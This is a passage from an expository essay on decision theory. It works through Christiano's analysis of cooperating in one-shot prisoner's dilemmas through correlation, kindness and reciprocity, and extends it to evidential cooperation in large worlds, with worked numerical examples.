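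R depends on how good Oru's predictions are and how much he acts on them. Suppose he predicts that Vera will cooperate with probability 0.8 if she is in fact going to, and with probability 0.3 if she isn't. Suppose also that he cooperates 90 per cent of the time when he predicts cooperation and 10 per cent of the time when he doesn't. Then

R = (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

From Vera's point of view, a given rise in the probability that Oru cooperates is worth the same wherever it comes from. So R simply joins the sum, and she should cooperate if

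K + C + R > 0.5

An R of 0.4 is not enough by itself, but adding a C of 0.05 and a K of 0.15 would make it enough.

Christiano suggests two ways to think about R. The first is as a logical form of *tit for tat*, the strategy of copying what an opponent did in the previous round. There are no rounds here, but predictions take the place of earlier rounds. Oru's prediction of Vera involves what she predicts about him, which involves what he predicts about her, and so on. The second, which he finds more convincing, is as trade. A seller hands over a toaster because the buyer will pay a dollar for it and wouldn't pay otherwise. Talking makes such deals easier, but two people who can predict each other could in principle make them without talking.

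If each player waits for a sign that the other will cooperate, it isn't obvious that either ever will. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solves this problem for computer programs that can read each other's code. One of the paper's programs looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate.

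The two programs don't need identical code, and neither will ever cooperate with an opponent that defects. People can't inspect each other this way, so for Vera the incentive depends on how well Oru can predict her. Under CDT she usually has no such incentive, because he has already made his prediction. The exception is if he predicts her by running a simulation so detailed that she might be the simulated Vera, since her choice could then cause his.

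### Whether reciprocity is a separate thing

One commenter on the post sees no principled difference between C and R. Two people's decisions can be correlated for many reasons, and their predictions of each other are only one. What counts as a prediction is also unclear. Vera may have genes for kindness because her ancestors kept meeting people who were kind for much the same reasons that Oru might be. Her kindness would then be a sort of prediction about him. So would rules of thumb she learned from dealing with others. The commenter considers drawing the line at a moment in time. Everything Vera knew before then would be background correlation, and all her later thinking could count as reciprocity. But the commenter doubts that this line is any clearer.

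The commenter would rather have Vera go through the parts of her decision procedure one at a time, from inherited drives to her latest guess about Oru. For each part, she would ask whether things would have gone better if it had been different, given that Oru might then have been different too. If she had evolved to be kinder, for example, perhaps he would have as well. She would then decide using the improved procedure. This approach doesn't need the distinction, but it relies on judgments about what would have happened in the nearest alternative world. The commenter admits that nobody has a good way to make those judgments, so Vera could justify only small changes.

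Christiano concedes that "correlation" was a confusing name for one source of correlation and says he should have called it *similarity*, but he maintains that the distinction is real. Two people may choose alike because similar processes produced them or because they run similar algorithms. Or one may base her choice on a model she has built to resemble the other. Neither is a special case of the other, and he doesn't claim that they cover everything. On the genes, he argues that meeting kind people is no reason to become kind. The story works only if the ancestors met people who were kind under certain conditions and so learned to be kind under those conditions, which he would count as reciprocity.

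*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a collection of answers to common doubts, uses Christiano's distinction to separate two proposals for cooperating with people one can't contact. The first relies on the two sides being similar, and the second relies on each predicting what the other will do in return. A commenter replies that similarity needs prediction too. Suppose Vera is just like Oru except that she reasons about their correlation and he doesn't. That difference could destroy the correlation, so she has to check that it survives her reasoning about it, which begins to look like the second proposal again. Another participant agrees that the boundary is blurred but points out that one could in principle be correlated with a rock without being able to trade with it.

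Extreme cases support Christiano. If Vera and Oru are nearly identical but know nothing about each other, C is high and R is zero. If Oru is utterly alien but an excellent predictor who rewards cooperation, R is high and C is zero. Different events would also eliminate C and R. For example, if Oru had to seal his choice before he learned anything about Vera, he couldn't respond to her in particular, so R would fall to zero and C would be unaffected. In ordinary cases it may be impossible to measure the two separately, but in a single game only their sum matters.

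### How well people predict each other

Christiano expects R to be small between people today. He thinks a large R would require far better predictions than we can make, though not a literal simulation. Players who can bind themselves in advance are in a better position, because a commitment is much easier to predict than a free choice. A commenter considers this too pessimistic. He says he can tell which of his friends would cooperate in such a game, and that he makes several decisions a week with a similar structure. He argues that people are mostly honest about how they reason, so one can ask them and predict that they will do what they described.

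In a 1993 study by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people who had spent a short time together predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated this result in three studies. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* also finds that people can judge how cooperative most strangers are from very little information. By contrast, in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had students talk in groups of three and then play a prisoner's dilemma they hadn't been told to expect. The students couldn't reliably guess what the others had done. The participants in the 1993 study knew during their conversation that a game would follow, which may account for some of the difference.

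Even good predictions may not produce a large R. Suppose Vera has cooperated in nine out of ten past games, and a friend who knows this predicts that she will cooperate again. The friend will be right about 90 per cent of the time, but he would have made the same prediction if she were about to defect, so R is zero. Christiano makes this point in reply to the commenter. R depends on how much the other player's estimate differs between when Vera cooperates and when she defects. Much of that estimate comes from her past behavior and from other people like her, neither of which varies with the decision she still has to make.

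Predictions can also beat chance without R being above the threshold. Suppose observers predict cooperation for 70 per cent of those who go on to cooperate and for 50 per cent of those who go on to defect. If the observers then always made the same choice they predicted the other player would make, R would be only 0.2. It would be even lower for a player who already knew what sort of impression she makes. Christiano thinks R is clearly far below 1 for someone who follows EDT. He is less sure about UDT, where he says a value above 0.5 is "not crazy".

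### Many games at once

So far, Vera has considered a single game. Now suppose the universe is so large that games like hers take place all over it, each between two players drawn at random. Vera has a C and a K for every other player, and both numbers are 1 for herself. Let E[C] and E[K] be the averages of C and K over all players, including Vera. For simplicity, we ignore reciprocity.

If Vera cooperates, the proportion of players who cooperate rises by E[C]. Each additional cooperator spares an opponent a 2 per cent risk of death. Because the opponents are random players, she values each of their lives at E[K] on average. Per player, the benefit is therefore

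2% × E[C] × E[K]

Each additional cooperator also takes on a 1 per cent risk. But these people aren't random players. They are the ones who cooperate because Vera does, or more exactly whose cooperating becomes more probable when she cooperates. A player with a high C is more likely to be among them, so Vera has to weight the value she places on each player by that player's C. The cost per player is

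1% × E[C × K]

where E[C × K] is the average of the product. She should cooperate if the benefit exceeds the cost:

2 × E[C] × E[K] > E[C × K]

Those who decide as Vera does bear the costs of cooperating, and everyone receives the benefits. Under the rule, she should cooperate if she values those who decide as she does less than twice as much as she values the average player. Christiano calls the relevant quantity the correlation between C and K. It is a *decision-value correlation*, a tendency for the people whose decisions are correlated with hers to be the people whose benefit she values.

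In a small universe this correlation is strong, because Vera herself has the highest possible value of both. Suppose every other player has C = K = 0.01. The next table gives the total benefits and harms across all players, in percentage points of risk weighted by how much Vera values each person.

| Number of players | Benefit | Cost | Vera should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.01 | defect |
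| 9,600 | 1.96 | 1.96 | do either |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 101 | cooperate |

Vera's own risk accounts for one point of cost in every row. Each extra stranger adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0001 points to the cost and about 0.01 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0002 points to the benefit. With about 9,600 players, this small net gain offsets her own risk. If she valued strangers a hundred times less, at K = 0.0001, it would take about 980,000 players.

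So cooperation can be right even though K + C is only 0.02 in Vera's own game, far below 0.5. The single-game rule is correct about that game but leaves out all the others. In a large universe, those other games contain nearly everything that changes when Vera cooperates and nearly everything she cares about.

Even a C of 0.01 can matter to Vera's decision, because small influences add up, as they did for the voter in New Jersey. With a million players, it means about 10,000 extra cooperators. As *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* points out, if the influences are independent of each other, she can be nearly certain that the number will be close to 10,000. She would be gambling on a remote possibility only if the influences were perfectly correlated, with a 1 per cent chance that she influences everyone and a 99 per cent chance that she influences nobody. The expected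 benefit would be the same, but almost all of it would depend on the 1 per cent chance.

### Impartial and selfish players

The strangers in the table all had the same K, so the table doesn't show how different impartial and selfish players are. Suppose Vera cares above all about forests, wherever in the universe they are, and values a player's survival only if that player would protect forests. One player in a hundred would, but Oru would not. For Vera, then, K is 1 for herself and for one stranger in a hundred, and 0 for everyone else. C is again 0.01 with all the strangers, whatever they care about.

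If there are a million players, Vera's cooperation is again a sign of about 10,000 extra cooperators. About 100 of them protect forests, so the added risk to people she values is 101 points, including one point for Vera herself. About 100 of the 10,000 opponents who benefit also protect forests, and each of them is two points safer, for a total of 200. So Vera should cooperate with Oru, although she places no value on his life and his choice is almost independent of hers.

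Suppose Vera is selfish, so that K is 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. The only loss from cooperating that matters to her is her own 1 point, and the only benefit is from Oru's cooperating, which is worth 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 points. She should defect, even if there were a billion players, because the other games contain nobody she cares about. It makes little difference if she also cares about exact copies of herself, because copies add to the losses as well as the gains. They all decide as she does, so with 1,000 copies among the million players, cooperating loses 1,000 points that she cares about and gains about 22.

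If the only people Vera values are certain to choose as she does, E[C × K] equals E[K], and the rule reduces to E[C] > 0.5. A selfish player in a single game faced the same condition, but with one opponent's C instead of an average. For an impartial player whose values have nothing to do with how people decide, E[C × K] almost equals E[C] × E[K] in a large enough universe. The benefit of cooperating is then about twice the cost, so she should cooperate however small C and K are. Christiano thinks most people are a mixture of the two types, so what they should do depends on the proportions.

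The use of K in this argument can be misleading, since the argument doesn't require kindness in the ordinary sense. In the comments on *Three reasons to cooperate*, one reader points out that a machine that wants only paperclips would have the same reason to cooperate, provided it also wants paperclips far away. Another reader objects that Christiano's game differs from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as usually understood, in which people promote each other's values, not each other's survival. Christiano answers that survival is an example of something a player might care about.

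The calculation also treats C as fixed for each player, but C depends on the opponent too. A copy of Vera playing against a rock would have nobody to help, and might well choose differently. Christiano suggests that it makes most sense for Vera to cooperate when someone who decides like her might have held her opponent's values. He expects that working this out would strengthen the case for cooperation among impartial players, but says there is a good chance that his whole picture is wrong.

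A strong correlation between strangers' decisions and their values would undermine Vera's reason to cooperate. If the 10,000 extra cooperators included 300 forest protectors instead of 100, the cost would be 301 points against a benefit of 200, and Vera should defect. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that people's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of people who share their values.

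## The wormhole game again: what the other player knows about you

Oru's ability to predict Vera gave her little reason to cooperate in her own game, because his expectations depended so little on the decision she still had to make. Christiano argues in *Three reasons to cooperate* that even a poor prediction can matter a great deal once she counts all the other people she could be, as far as Oru knows. How much it matters depends on which facts about her he has noticed.

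### The people Vera might be

Suppose Oru can tell only that his opponent tends to overthink things. Many people fit that description, and he can't distinguish Vera from the rest. Let S be the set of people she might be, given what he knows. The universe is again so large that games like theirs take place all over it, and each person in S faces a player who knows as much about that person as Oru knows about Vera.

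Oru and the players in his position reciprocate. Let r measure how strongly they do so. It equals the probability that Oru cooperates when he is certain that Vera will, minus the probability that he cooperates when he is certain that she won't. If these probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, r is 0.8. Assume that between these two extremes, his probability of cooperating rises linearly with his confidence that she will cooperate.

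Now let S contain 1,000 people whose average C is 0.04, counting Vera's own C as 1. If she cooperates, the effects follow in this order:

1. She should expect 40 more cooperators in S than if she defects, herself included.
2. Each extra cooperator raises the share of cooperators in S by a thousandth. Oru and his counterparts can't tell which member of S they are facing, so if they judge S accurately, their estimate for every member rises by a thousandth too. With 40 extra cooperators, it rises by four percentage points.
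3. Because r is 0.8, they cooperate more often by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.
4. Each time one of them cooperates, it spares a person in S two points of risk. On average, everyone in S is safer by 0.064 points.
5. The 40 extra cooperators take on one point of risk each.

Vera is worse off, since she takes on one point of risk and gets back 0.064. But the thousand people together gain 64 points and lose 40.

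Whether that is a good result by her lights depends on whom she values. Everyone in S shares the benefit equally, so she weights it by the average K. The extra cooperators bear the cost, so she weights it by the K of each person multiplied by that person's C. Per person in S, the benefit is 2% × r × E[C] × E[K] and the cost is 1% × E[C × K]. She should therefore cooperate if

2r × E[C] × E[K] > E[C × K]

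where all the averages are over S. The rule for the whole population of players had the same form, without r and with averages over everybody. The beneficiaries are different, though. There the benefit went to the cooperators' opponents, and here it comes back to people who resemble Vera in the ways Oru can see.

This rule leaves out what happens to Oru and his counterparts. They gain two points for each extra cooperator in S and give up r points by reciprocating, so they are better off overall. If Vera values them, she has a further reason to cooperate. To keep that reason separate, we assume that she doesn't value them at all.

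### Causes that Oru can see

If C and K were unrelated within S, E[C × K] would equal E[C] × E[K], and Vera should cooperate whenever r is above one half. In practice, C and K are likely to be related because they have common causes. Christiano's example is overthinking. A person who overthinks may approach the game much as Vera does, and may also have come to similar views about what matters.

Suppose that r is 1 and that a quarter of all players overthink, Vera among them. For those players, C is 0.04 and K is 0.8. For everyone else, C is 0 and K is 0.2. There are so many players that Vera's own C and K make no difference to the averages. What she should do then depends on whether Oru has noticed her habit:

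| What Oru knows | E[C] | E[K] | 2 × E[C] × E[K] | E[C × K] | Vera should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.007 | 0.008 | defect |
| That she overthinks | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.032 | cooperate |

When Oru knows nothing about Vera, the extra cooperators are all overthinkers, whom she values at 0.8, but they protect a whole population that she values at only 0.35 on average. Each point of risk they take produces two points of safety, which isn't enough because 0.8 is more than twice 0.35. When Oru has noticed the habit, S consists of overthinkers, so Vera values the people who take the risk and the people who benefit equally, and the two points of safety outweigh the one point of risk.

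The decision-value correlation, measured as the covariance E[C × K] − E[C] × E[K], falls from 0.0045 to 0 in the second row. This is screening off, as in Rose's test, because C and K are independent given the habit. But Rose's test removed a correlation between two people's *choices*, which had been her reason to cooperate, while Oru's observation removes one between choices and *values*, which had been Vera's reason to defect. It also matters that Oru makes the observation, because Vera knew about her habit all along, and her knowing it didn't narrow the set of people he might take her for.

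Oru doesn't have to notice every common cause. Suppose half of the overthinkers have studied philosophy, and C is 0.06 and K is 0.9 for them, compared with 0.02 and 0.7 for the other half. If Oru sees only that Vera overthinks, the two sides of the rule are 0.064 and 0.034. Vera should still cooperate, though r now has to be above 0.53 instead of 0.5. If Oru also finds out that she has studied philosophy, the remaining correlation disappears and the requirement returns to 0.5.

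Oru does not have to be sure of what he sees, either. In the original example, let q be the share of overthinkers among the people Vera might be. The rule then reduces to 0.2 + 0.6q > 0.4/r. If r is 1, q has to be above one third. It is a quarter before Oru has noticed anything, so any sign more than one and a half times as common among overthinkers as among other people would be enough. If r is 0.8, he has to be more than 50 per cent confident that she overthinks, and if r is 0.6, more than 78 per cent. If r is 0.5 or lower, even certainty is not enough.

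### Selfish players, and how many people fit the description

A K of 0.8 for strangers is high, but the verdicts would be the same if every K were a tenth as large, since both sides of the rule would shrink by the same factor. The number of people required in S would change, though, because Vera's own risk counts for more when she values the others less.

Suppose everyone else in S is an overthinker for whom C is 0.04 and K is 0.08, while both are 1 for Vera. With r at 1, the totals in points of risk, weighted by how much she values each person, are:

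| Other people in S | Benefit | Cost | Vera should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.00 | cooperate |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.32 | defect |
| 300 | 2.16 | 1.96 | cooperate |
| 10,000 | 64.2 | 33.0 | cooperate |

She should cooperate if there is only one other person Oru can't tell her apart from, or if there are 238 or more. For any number in between, she should defect, because his prediction then depends too little on her own choice, and too few other people share the benefit to make up for that.

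So it isn't always better for Oru to know more about Vera. If he knows that she overthinks and then learns where she grew up, S might shrink from 10,000 people to 100. If where she grew up has no connection with C or K, the decision-value correlation doesn't improve, but she should now defect because S is smaller. This is less of a worry if the universe is so large that any description Oru could give would fit a vast number of people.

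Now suppose that Vera is selfish. The only person she values is then herself, with a C of 1, so E[C × K] equals E[K], as it did in the rule for the whole population. What remains is

E[C] > 1/(2r)

Even with r at 1, the average C in S has to be above one half. It was 0.01 when Oru knew nothing and 0.04 when he knew that she overthinks, so his observation raised the average but left it far below one half.

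Oru could remove a selfish player's decision-value correlation only by singling her out. If he could narrow S down to Vera and one stranger with a C of 0.04, the average C would be 0.52 and Vera should cooperate. With two such strangers, it would be 0.36 and she should defect. Christiano therefore expects this sort of cooperation between selfish players to need something like a detailed simulation.

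If Vera were slightly less selfish and valued each overthinking stranger at a ten-thousandth of her own survival, S would have to contain about 230,000 of them before she should cooperate with a poor predictor.

An impartial player can have as strong a reason to cooperate with a poor predictor as with a perfect one. If Oru could identify Vera completely, S would contain only her, all three averages would be 1, and the rule would be 2r > 1. If S is very large but decisions and values are uncorrelated within it, the averages cancel and the rule is again 2r > 1.

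This may be why a simple rule of thumb works better than expected. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano proposes choosing the act that would have the best consequences if choosing it let everyone know you are the kind of person who chooses it. *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the transcript of an interview with Robert Wiblin, applies a similar idea to secrets. Someone tempted to pass on a secret should weigh the good it would do against the fact that nobody would have confided in her if she were known to pass secrets on.

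The pretence is literally false, because her friends can't read her mind. They see only that she seems discreet, so they trust her about as much as they trust other people who seem discreet. But if she cares about those people and what they could do with the trust, she can count the effects on all of them. Christiano says in the interview that the rule looks silly at first, but that the complicated analysis ends up closer to it than you would have guessed.

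### Observations that create a correlation

So far, the argument has assumed that Oru observes a *cause* of Vera's decisions and values. If he instead observes something that her habits of thought and her values both helped cause, he may create a correlation between the two where there was none.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) illustrates this with guests at a party. Some later have a fever because they ate tainted sandwiches, and others because they had already caught the flu. Among all the guests, eating the sandwiches and having the flu are unrelated. But among those with a fever, anyone who avoided the sandwiches must have had the flu, so the two are negatively correlated. Statisticians call a common effect such as the fever a *collider*, because the arrows from its two causes meet there in a causal diagram.

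For two causes that are independent to begin with, Nguyen and colleagues prove a simple formula for the sign of the new correlation among people who show the effect. It is the sign of

p₀₀ × p₁₁ − p₁₀ × p₀₁

where p₁₁ is the probability of the effect when both causes are present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are its probabilities when only the first or only the second is present, and p₀₀ is its probability when neither is. If the flu and the sandwiches each always produce a fever and nothing else does, the formula gives 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1.

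A positive result would be bad for Vera because the people who decide as she does would also be the people she values. Suppose half of all players overthink and have a C of 0.04, while the other half have a C of 0. A fifth of each half cares about forests. Vera values those people's survival as much as her own and doesn't value anyone else's. C and K are therefore unrelated.

A petition to protect a forest has gone round. People who don't overthink sign whatever anyone hands them. Overthinkers sign only if they really care about forests. Out of every 1,000 people, 500 of the signatures come from people who don't overthink and 100 from people who do. In the formula, with overthinking as the first cause and a love of forests as the second, this gives 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so the correlation among signers is positive. With r at 1, Vera's figures are:

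| What Oru knows | E[C] | E[K] | 2 × E[C] × E[K] | E[C × K] | Vera should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.0080 | 0.0040 | cooperate |
| That she signed | 0.007 | 0.33 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 | defect |
| That she signed and overthinks | 0.040 | 1.00 | 0.0800 | 0.0400 | cooperate |

Her signature is accurate evidence that she may care about forests, and it makes the average person in S more valuable to her. Still, it is bad if Oru sees only the signature. Every overthinker who signed cares about forests, compared with one in three of all signers, so the people who would lose from her cooperation are three times as valuable to her as those who would benefit. If Oru also sees that she overthinks, the two groups are equally valuable to her.

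A common effect can also help cooperation. Suppose we replace the petition with a society that admits anyone who overthinks or cares about forests. One in five of its overthinking members cares about forests, compared with one in three of all its members. If Oru knows only that Vera belongs to the society, she should cooperate for any r above 0.3, a weaker requirement than when C and K are unrelated.

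How a civilization picks its player can have the same effect as the petition or the society. Nguyen and colleagues discuss Joseph Berkson's 1946 example of hospital patients. Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation may be unrelated in the general population, but each can put a person in hospital, and among patients they may be positively or negatively correlated depending on how the sample was selected. If Vera's civilization chose her partly for how she thinks and partly for what she values, and Oru knows this, he has already conditioned on her selection, a common effect of both.

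This limits Christiano's claim that conditioning on what the other player knows "will tend to reduce" the correlation. The claim is plausible when the other player knows about things that influence both decisions and values, such as an upbringing or a habit of mind. But a stranger mostly sees behavior, and a signature, a career or a speech usually reflects both how someone thinks and what she wants. To know whether such an observation helps, Vera has to work out what caused it.

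### When Oru's estimate follows the truth

Christiano says the riskiest step in his argument is treating Oru's uncertainty as ignorance of Vera's identity. In this model, Oru doesn't know which member of S she is, but he is right about S as a whole, so any rise in the share of cooperators in S raises his expectation by the same amount. The size of C drops out because a tiny correlation with other people's decisions comes with an equally tiny correlation with Oru's expectation.

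An example shows how much this step requires. Suppose overthinkers cooperate at a rate of either 30 or 50 per cent, and both rates are equally likely at first. If Vera cooperates, the probability of the higher rate rises to 62.5 per cent, and if she defects it falls to 41.7 per cent. Multiplying the difference between these probabilities by the 20 points between the two rates gives a C of about 0.04, the figure used above.

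If Oru has read a perfectly reliable survey of overthinkers, he knows which rate is correct. Vera's cooperating then raises his estimate by 0.04 on average, as the model assumes. If he has no survey, he should put every overthinker's probability of cooperating at 40 per cent. This estimate is well calibrated, since it is right on average, but it stays the same whatever Vera does. Her cooperating is then still evidence that other overthinkers will risk cooperating, but not that anyone will reward them for it.

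If the survey is right three times out of four, Oru should discount it and estimate either 45 or 35 per cent. His estimate then moves by only 0.01, a quarter of what the model requires, and the benefit shrinks in proportion. With r at 1 and no decision-value correlation, the estimate has to move by at least half of what the model requires, so Vera should cooperate only if the survey is right more than about 85 per cent of the time. Oru therefore has to be a good judge of overthinkers in general, even if he is a very poor judge of which one he has met.

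Vera also has to judge how good Oru's information is, and people may not do this well. In an experiment by Agranov and Detkova (2026), people predicted how new evidence would change the beliefs of others. When the other person started from different beliefs, they rightly expected the evidence to bring that person closer to their own view, but their predictions depended too little on how good the evidence was. This is only indirect evidence about the wormhole game, but if the same weakness carries over, Vera may see too little difference between Oru having an excellent survey and having a hunch.

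When Oru is badly informed, Christiano enlarges S until Oru's beliefs about it are accurate again. If Oru doesn't know how overthinkers decide, the people Vera might be include overthinkers who cooperate at one rate and overthinkers who cooperate at the other. That is straightforward if both kinds exist somewhere in the universe. But logic might determine what the overthinkers conclude, as it determines the product of two numbers. Then S would include people who couldn't exist, and Vera would have to count benefits to them, much as Ines would have to care about the case where a digit of π is even after learning that it is odd.

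### Before or after Vera updates

The survey also shows why Christiano thinks the model fits UDT much better than EDT. Suppose Vera has read the same perfectly reliable survey as Oru, which puts the overthinkers' rate at 50 per cent. If she updates on it, she knows that rate and Oru's estimate, and her own choice is no evidence about either, so C is 0 for every other overthinker. That leaves only the risk to herself to consider, so by EDT she should defect.

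It would be even worse if she had read a survey that she and Oru both knew was unreliable. She could then treat his estimate as fixed, but the true rate would still be uncertain. Her cooperating would be evidence that other overthinkers were taking on risk, but not that players like Oru were responding to it.

If Vera is updateless, her policy is still evidence about the overthinkers' rate, the survey's results and what Oru concludes from them. The two correlations stay equal as long as Oru's information is good, whatever Vera has since found out. Christiano thinks the model might be wrong even for UDT and needs more thought.

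Not everyone will accept that Vera should ignore what she has read. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires a person's choices at different times to fit together. He relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*, on which a person at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. On this view, the Vera who has read the survey has no more obligation to follow her earlier self's plan than a stranger's.

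Christiano thinks much of this dispute is about words. In the interview with Wiblin, he separates the choice between causal and evidential decision theory from the choice between updating and updateless theories. He thinks most causal decision theorists would agree that they should, if they could, turn themselves into people who do the updateless thing, but would deny that doing it is "right". But Vera, like the player who has already lost Omega's coin toss, may never have changed herself. If she simply follows EDT, Christiano's argument applies to her only while she doesn't know the evidence behind Oru's expectations.

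*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* remarks on a related puzzle. Learning a lot about a partner seems to help trade based on mutual prediction but hurt cooperation based on similarity. The paper tentatively suggests that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things, and the wormhole game supports this. It can help Vera if Oru learns what sort of person she is, but if she learns what he or the other overthinkers will do, her reason to cooperate weakens, as Dana's did at the post office.

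### What the players must know about each other's values

So far, we have assumed that Oru reciprocates. He would need a reason to, and the best one Christiano can offer is that Vera is more likely to cooperate if he does. Likewise, Vera's reason to cooperate is that Oru is more likely to cooperate if she does. In effect, each follows the policy "cooperate if the other player uses a policy like this one". Each therefore has their own set S, defined by what the other has noticed, and each has to satisfy the rule.

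Christiano suggests that such cooperation can start if both players are impartial enough, are inclined to follow the argument, and learn enough about each other to verify this. What Vera can verify about Oru affects r. If she can tell only that 60 per cent of players who look like him reciprocate fully, while the rest ignore their predictions, her r is 0.6. If he has seen that she overthinks, the two sides of her rule are then 0.038 and 0.032, so she should cooperate. If the share were 40 per cent, the two sides would be 0.026 and 0.032, and she should defect.

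Who is in S depends on what Oru can verify about Vera. Impartiality is a likely common cause, since impartial people have a reason that selfish people lack for following this argument. An impartial Vera may also value impartial people's survival more because of what they will do with it. If Oru can't verify that she is impartial, S includes selfish players, and the decision-value correlation remains.

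Selfish players would also like to look impartial, because players like Oru cooperate more with people they expect to cooperate. Suppose these impostors have a C of 0 and a K of 0.2, like the players who didn't overthink, and genuinely impartial players have the overthinkers' figures. If r is 1, Vera can tolerate almost two impostors for every genuine member of S. If r is 0.6, at least 78 per cent of S must be genuine. So the less sure Vera is that Oru reciprocates, the surer he has to be that she is genuine.

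### Christiano's own doubts

Christiano presents this as a rough sketch of his best guesses and says he wouldn't trust it to be correct or robust. The sketch leaves out some complications he knows about. For example, Vera should also respond to her prediction of Oru, so her choice is a policy that depends on what she expects of him, rather than simply "cooperate" or "defect". The rule also uses a single number, r, to summarize a chain of predictions about predictions.

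Estimating the quantities is a bigger problem. He thinks some of the correlations and frequencies across the universe are almost impossible to assess, and small differences between them can change the verdict, as when 0.007 fell just short of 0.008. If the decision-value correlation is as strong as DiGiovanni suspects, Vera should cooperate only if Oru has observed most of what produces it, and some of that may not be visible through a wormhole.

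Christiano says the argument has had only a minor effect on his attitude to some odd philosophical questions. But he thinks that people could analyze the basic situation much more carefully than he has, and that he would be far more comfortable with his conclusions if they reached similar ones.

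## A very large universe: do those who decide alike share values?

Oru could see Vera through the wormhole, and what he noticed about her determined which other people she had to take into account. If the universe is very large, nearly all of its inhabitants are too far away to ever notice anything about us. They can't respond to us in particular, so reciprocity gives us no reason to help them, and nothing they observe can remove a correlation between decisions and values. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that we help them anyway, because our helping is evidence that similar agents elsewhere help us, and the case for it depends only on C.

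Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". He uses "multiverse" for any world with enough agents, including a single universe that goes on forever in space.

### Help for strangers who will never know

In one of his examples, an agent, Mira, cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world that has little of it left. She could use her resources to reduce suffering by one more unit. Or she could do 100 units of good by the standards of agents elsewhere who care about other things, perhaps by founding a society that makes art, studies nature and lives happily. Considered alone, the first option is better for her goal. But somewhere there may be an art lover whose world is full of art, wars and suffering animals, and who could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little art. If the art lover reasons as Mira does, Mira's choosing the second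 option is evidence that the art lover will relieve the suffering.

Mira can help only agents who care about what happens in her part of the universe. As *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out, she can't give a distant agent the ice cream it wants to eat, but she can make green triangles if the agent finds them funny and would like the universe to contain more of them. She also has to care about what happens in distant places, or the art lover's help would be worth nothing to her.

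The agents who help her need not be the ones she helps. Oesterheld holds that she should even benefit cooperators who could never benefit her, because her choice may be correlated with those of others who can. (Alice, in the circle with Bob and Carol, likewise paid one person and hoped to receive from another.)

### Weak and negative correlations

Mira can hardly expect a C close to 1 with aliens, but she may not need one. In Oesterheld's example, she has an influence of 1 per cent on each of a billion agents, so she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if she does. As with Vera's million players, she can be confident of roughly that number as long as the influences are largely independent of each other.

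She might worry that some correlations are negative, so that her cooperating makes others less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld's lower bound on the average correlation in the donation game applies here too, however many agents there are.

This bound applies only to the average over everyone, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose half of all agents want less suffering and half want more art. Everyone in one half makes the same choice, and everyone in the other half makes the opposite one. The average C is then just below zero, which the bound allows, but if Mira cooperated, every art lover would defect. To dismiss this case, she has to rely on Oesterheld's other argument, that negative correlation is implausible between agents who reason alike.

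The numbers also affect what Mira should do if she is unsure which decision theory is right. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues known as the evidentialist's wager. If Mira cooperates, she loses one unit according to CDT but may gain many millions according to EDT. Weighting each theory by how probable she finds it, she should cooperate even if she gives EDT only a small probability. The collection agrees that someone nearly certain of CDT should be wary of acting on such a remote possibility, but argues that no one should be that certain of CDT.

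If the number of agents is infinite, these sums break down. Infinitely many copies of Mira who each gain a dollar have the same infinite total as infinitely many who each gain ten. According to the collection, infinite worlds cause trouble for every theory that adds up benefits, and several of the leading fixes restore the result that ten dollars each is better.

### Why the partners must want different things

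If all the agents who decide the way Mira does also wanted only to reduce suffering, she would have nobody to trade with. Her cooperation would be evidence that many agents with her own goal were spending their resources on art. So she has to compare her influence on agents who share her goal with her influence on agents who don't.

Suppose that as many agents share her values as share the art lover's, and that each of them faces a choice like hers. Let C_same be her average C with the first group, counting herself, and C_other her average C with the second. If she cooperates, each extra cooperator in the first group costs her goal one unit, while each in the second group brings it 100. By EDT, she should cooperate if

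100 × C_other > C_same

So Vera's correlation with agents who share her values can be up to a hundred times as strong as her correlation with the others. A larger universe doesn't change this comparison, because it adds agents to both groups. She needed many strangers to outweigh her concern for her own life, but once the universe is large enough for that, making it larger no longer helps.

If there are 100 equally common value systems instead of two, the limit on the ratio of Mira's C_same to her C_other depends on how many of them one act can serve. A society that makes art and does science might please the holders of several. If each cooperator could bring 100 units to every other value system at once, the limit would be 9,900. If each had to pick one of the other 99 at random, only one in 99 cooperators would help reduce suffering, and the limit would be 100 again.

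### A model of the trade

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats ECL as a game with a large number n of players, each in a separate universe. Each player's *type* consists of her values and her situation. A player knows her own type, t, and assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other player having type t′.

The model assumes that the utility a player gets is the sum of what every player contributes to it. That fits someone who cares about the total amount of well-being, but not someone who cares about the average. If u(t′ → t) is what a player of type t′ produces by the values of type t, then a player of type t expects

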